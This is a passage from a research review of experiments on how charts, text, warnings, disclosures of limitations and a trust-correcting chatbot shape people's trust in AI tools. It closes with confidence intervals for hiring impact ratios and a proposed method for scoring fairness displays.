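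The format of a display can also change people's opinions, but not always in the same direction. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 people and analysed the answers of 75. Participants judged whether an algorithm should use particular details, such as age or previous convictions, to predict whether someone would repay a loan or reoffend. Some read the data as text and others saw scatterplots. Text made people more willing to let the algorithm use directly relevant details, such as loan size, but less willing to let it use age.

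Some people who saw scatterplots said they struggled to read them. People who were better at reading graphs gave lower fairness ratings, averaging 55% in the group with the best graph-reading scores and 65% in the group with the worst. But van Berkel and colleagues did not treat any rating as right or wrong, and participants were judging an algorithm's inputs, not its results. The experiment therefore shows that format affects fairness ratings, but not which format helps people judge a hiring tool.

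Participants in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* saw the returns from two investment models and chose between them. One gave men and women equal returns, and the other earned more on average but favoured one sex. In the first experiment, people chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% of the time when they saw bar charts. In a second experiment, which tested more designs but fewer levels of return, they chose it slightly more often with bar charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). The researchers caution against comparing the two experiments directly because the returns differed. Even so, an employer has little reason to expect that replacing charts with text will, by itself, help people judge fairness better.

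Warnings had a larger effect. In a third experiment, all participants saw bar charts, some with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". People chose the fair model 38.0% of the time without a warning and 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model. When the warning was on the fair model instead, the figure fell to 25.4%, even though participants could have checked it against the bars beneath, which showed equal returns for men and women.

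Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, varied both a model's bias and how they presented it. Their studies of 818 people used charts that showed which details pushed a model towards approving or refusing a loan. When people understood the charts of biased models better, they noticed more bias and trusted the models less, as they should.

When Kaufman and colleagues made a model less biased, trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations. When they left the model alone and changed only the chart, so that people perceived less bias, trust still rose by 0.19 standard deviations. On average, then, participants' trust responded to the model's actual bias, as it should, but also to presentation alone. Reducing the actual bias had the larger effect, though how much larger depends on how much the researchers chose to reduce it. The charts explained individual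 decisions, so they would be of limited use for finding a gap in selection rates.

### Telling people about a model's limitations

A vendor can also tell people what its tool gets wrong. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 adults in the UK and a model that looks for skin cancer in photographs. The experiment was about accuracy, not fairness. Each participant got one of five introductions to the model:

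- no examples of its predictions
- two confident predictions
- two unconfident predictions
- one confident and one unconfident prediction
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction

Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions. For each, they saw the photograph, the model's estimate, a score for its reliability, and a map of the areas that had influenced the estimate.

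People who had seen the demonstration of the model's weaknesses trusted its predictions more (73 out of 100) than people who had seen no examples (67). This may be because frankness makes a developer seem careful. If so, the developer of a poor model could also gain trust by being frank. Ventura and colleagues used only one model, so they couldn't test this.

Higher trust could still be an improvement if people had trusted the model too little. To test this, Ventura and colleagues compared trust ratings with six measures of the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases each person saw. The gap between trust and performance differed significantly between these two groups for only three of the six.

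They also found no evidence that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases, although the statistical models meant to test this directly did not give reliable estimates. There was reason to expect little improvement because participants never learned the correct diagnoses, like a recruiter who never finds out how rejected applicants would have done.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they got. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and on average the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, while the introduction accounted for another 3%. But much of the set's apparent effect may be arithmetic. If everyone rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained 55% would look 15 points too trusting.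 The set would then account for all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had responded to it. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction for another 5%.

### Correcting trust while people use a system

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot system that tries to detect misplaced trust and correct it during use. Fifteen people tested it, five each on tasks in hiring, finance and law. After each reply, they accepted or rejected it and gave ratings, which the system turned into a trust score between 0 and 1. Without telling participants, an observer sometimes made the chatbot introduce or correct mistakes, and recorded each event. These records lowered or raised a separate score for the chatbot's trustworthiness. The system then compared the two scores:

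gap = trust score − trustworthiness score

In the hiring tasks, a gap above 0.08 counted as overtrust and one below −0.08 as undertrust.

The trustworthiness score started at 0.925 in every session because that was the underlying model's result on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Participants' trust started at 0.658 on average, a gap of −0.267. Neither score measured fairness. All 15 participants counted as undertrusting the chatbot before they had asked it anything, and the system's standard message for undertrust was that they could rely on the chatbot. A screening tool that worked this way could encourage recruiters to rely on it before anyone had compared its results for men and women.

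When people trusted the chatbot too much, the system reminded them to check its output for mistakes. The reminder alone left trust scores unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions. Overtrust decreased on all six occasions when the chatbot also corrected a mistake, but on only one of four when it just added explanatory detail.

The result for corrections is weaker than it looks, because the observer recorded each correction as evidence that the chatbot was trustworthy. The gap therefore narrowed because the chatbot's score rose. The participant's trust also rose on three of the six occasions. The observer chose when to intervene, and Ding and colleagues say the study can't establish cause and effect. They want the next version to track the evidence behind each score so that it can determine whether the person or the machine is responsible for a gap.

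### Remedies that still need testing

Verheyden and colleagues propose building comprehension checks into fairness dashboards. A user might have to say whether the overall score would rise or fall if a group's results got worse, and see a short explanation after a wrong answer. This could catch someone who reads the impact ratio backwards, but they haven't tested whether it improves judgments. Since many people in their study chose the right definition but couldn't explain it, a check should probably require people to use the figures. For example, a recruiter could see that 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women got through, and have to say whether that meets the four-fifths rule.

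They also suggest that when an organisation consults people about fairness, it should give more weight to those who understand the measures. This would keep people who are confidently wrong from dominating a discussion, but it could exclude people who have a lot at stake. In the second study by Saha and colleagues, people with a university degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. Applicants with less education may be just as exposed to a biased tool, and they can know what has happened to them without understanding false negative rates. It would be safer to respond to a wrong answer by improving the explanation.

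Another proposal is to state how uncertain a figure is. For an impact ratio, an auditor could give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true ratio in about 95% of audits. Its limits are approximately:

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m))

Here a is the number of women recommended out of n, and b is the number of men recommended out of m. With the call-centre tool's selection rates, the range depends heavily on how many people applied:

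| Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 1.37 |
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 1,200 of 2,000 | 900 of 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.80 |

The ranges let a recruiter tell these audits apart even though the ratio is the same. But people may misuse a range. A vendor with the middle result could say that the true ratio might be 0.98 without mentioning that it might equally be 0.57.

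The skin cancer and chatbot experiments offer little guidance on this. Ventura and colleagues showed everyone the reliability scores, so they couldn't compare people's judgments with and without the scores. Ding and colleagues recorded only two occasions when the chatbot explained its uncertainty. In both studies, the uncertainty concerned individual answers, not a gap between groups.

The statistical case for reporting results by position is strong, because a pooled ratio can hide large gaps, but the reports also need testing on the people who would read them. An employer with 40 positions would have 40 sets of figures, many based on few applicants. FairAware's users rated the mental effort of their tasks at 6.2 out of 7, and they were examining only one algorithm. A recruiter would probably do better with a page that opened on the position she is filling, gave a range for its ratio and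 linked to the other positions. An experiment could compare that page with a pooled figure and a full list of positions.

### How to score a display

Schoeffer and Kuehl's standard for explanations suggests a way to score any display. Researchers can show it with a fair tool and an unfair one and compare how many people trust each:

1. Choose a measure of fairness and two tools that differ on it but are otherwise alike, for example with impact ratios of 0.95 and 0.75.
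2. Assign each person at random to one of the tools, with or without the display.
3. Ask everyone whether they trust the tool to recommend women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men.
4. Calculate the score:

score = (fair − unfair, with the display) − (fair − unfair, without it)

"Fair" and "unfair" stand for the percentage of people who trust each tool. The method combines the fairness and presentation tests.

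Suppose 600 recruiters take part, 100 in each of six groups. They all see a few sample recommendations. Some see nothing else, some also see a seal, and some also see an audit table with the tool's own figures:

| | Trust the fair tool | Trust the unfair tool | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 10 points | – |
| Seal | 75 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 10 points | 0 |
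| Audit table | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 points | 30 |

The seal raises trust in both tools by 20 points, so it scores 0 and fails. A vendor that tested it only on the fair tool could truthfully advertise a 20-point rise in trust. The audit table would look worse in that test because it raises trust in the fair tool by only 15 points.

The seal doesn't help recruiters reach the right verdict either. Without a display, 55 trust the fair tool and 55 don't trust the unfair one, so 110 of 200 verdicts are correct. With the seal, 75 trust the fair tool but only 35 don't trust the unfair one, so the total is still 110. With the audit table, it is 140. If only a quarter of the tools on the market were fair, the seal would lower the share of correct verdicts from 55% to 45%.

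A real experiment would need more people. With 100 in each group, the margin of error on the seal's score is about 19 points either way, so the display could still be useful or harmful even if it scored 0. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,400 people per group. Researchers could use fewer people by asking each one to judge several tools, but participants might then look for differences they would miss in ordinary use.

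The experiment should also reflect who can get the display in practice. Putting the same seal on both tools is a reasonable test if any vendor can buy one. But suppose the certifier approves 90% of fair tools and 30% of unfair ones, as in the earlier example, and recruiters react as in the table, treating a tool without a seal as they would if seals didn't exist. Then 73% would trust the fair tools and 51% the unfair ones, a difference of 22 points. The seal's score would be 12, even though recruiters were no better at judging the tools that had it.
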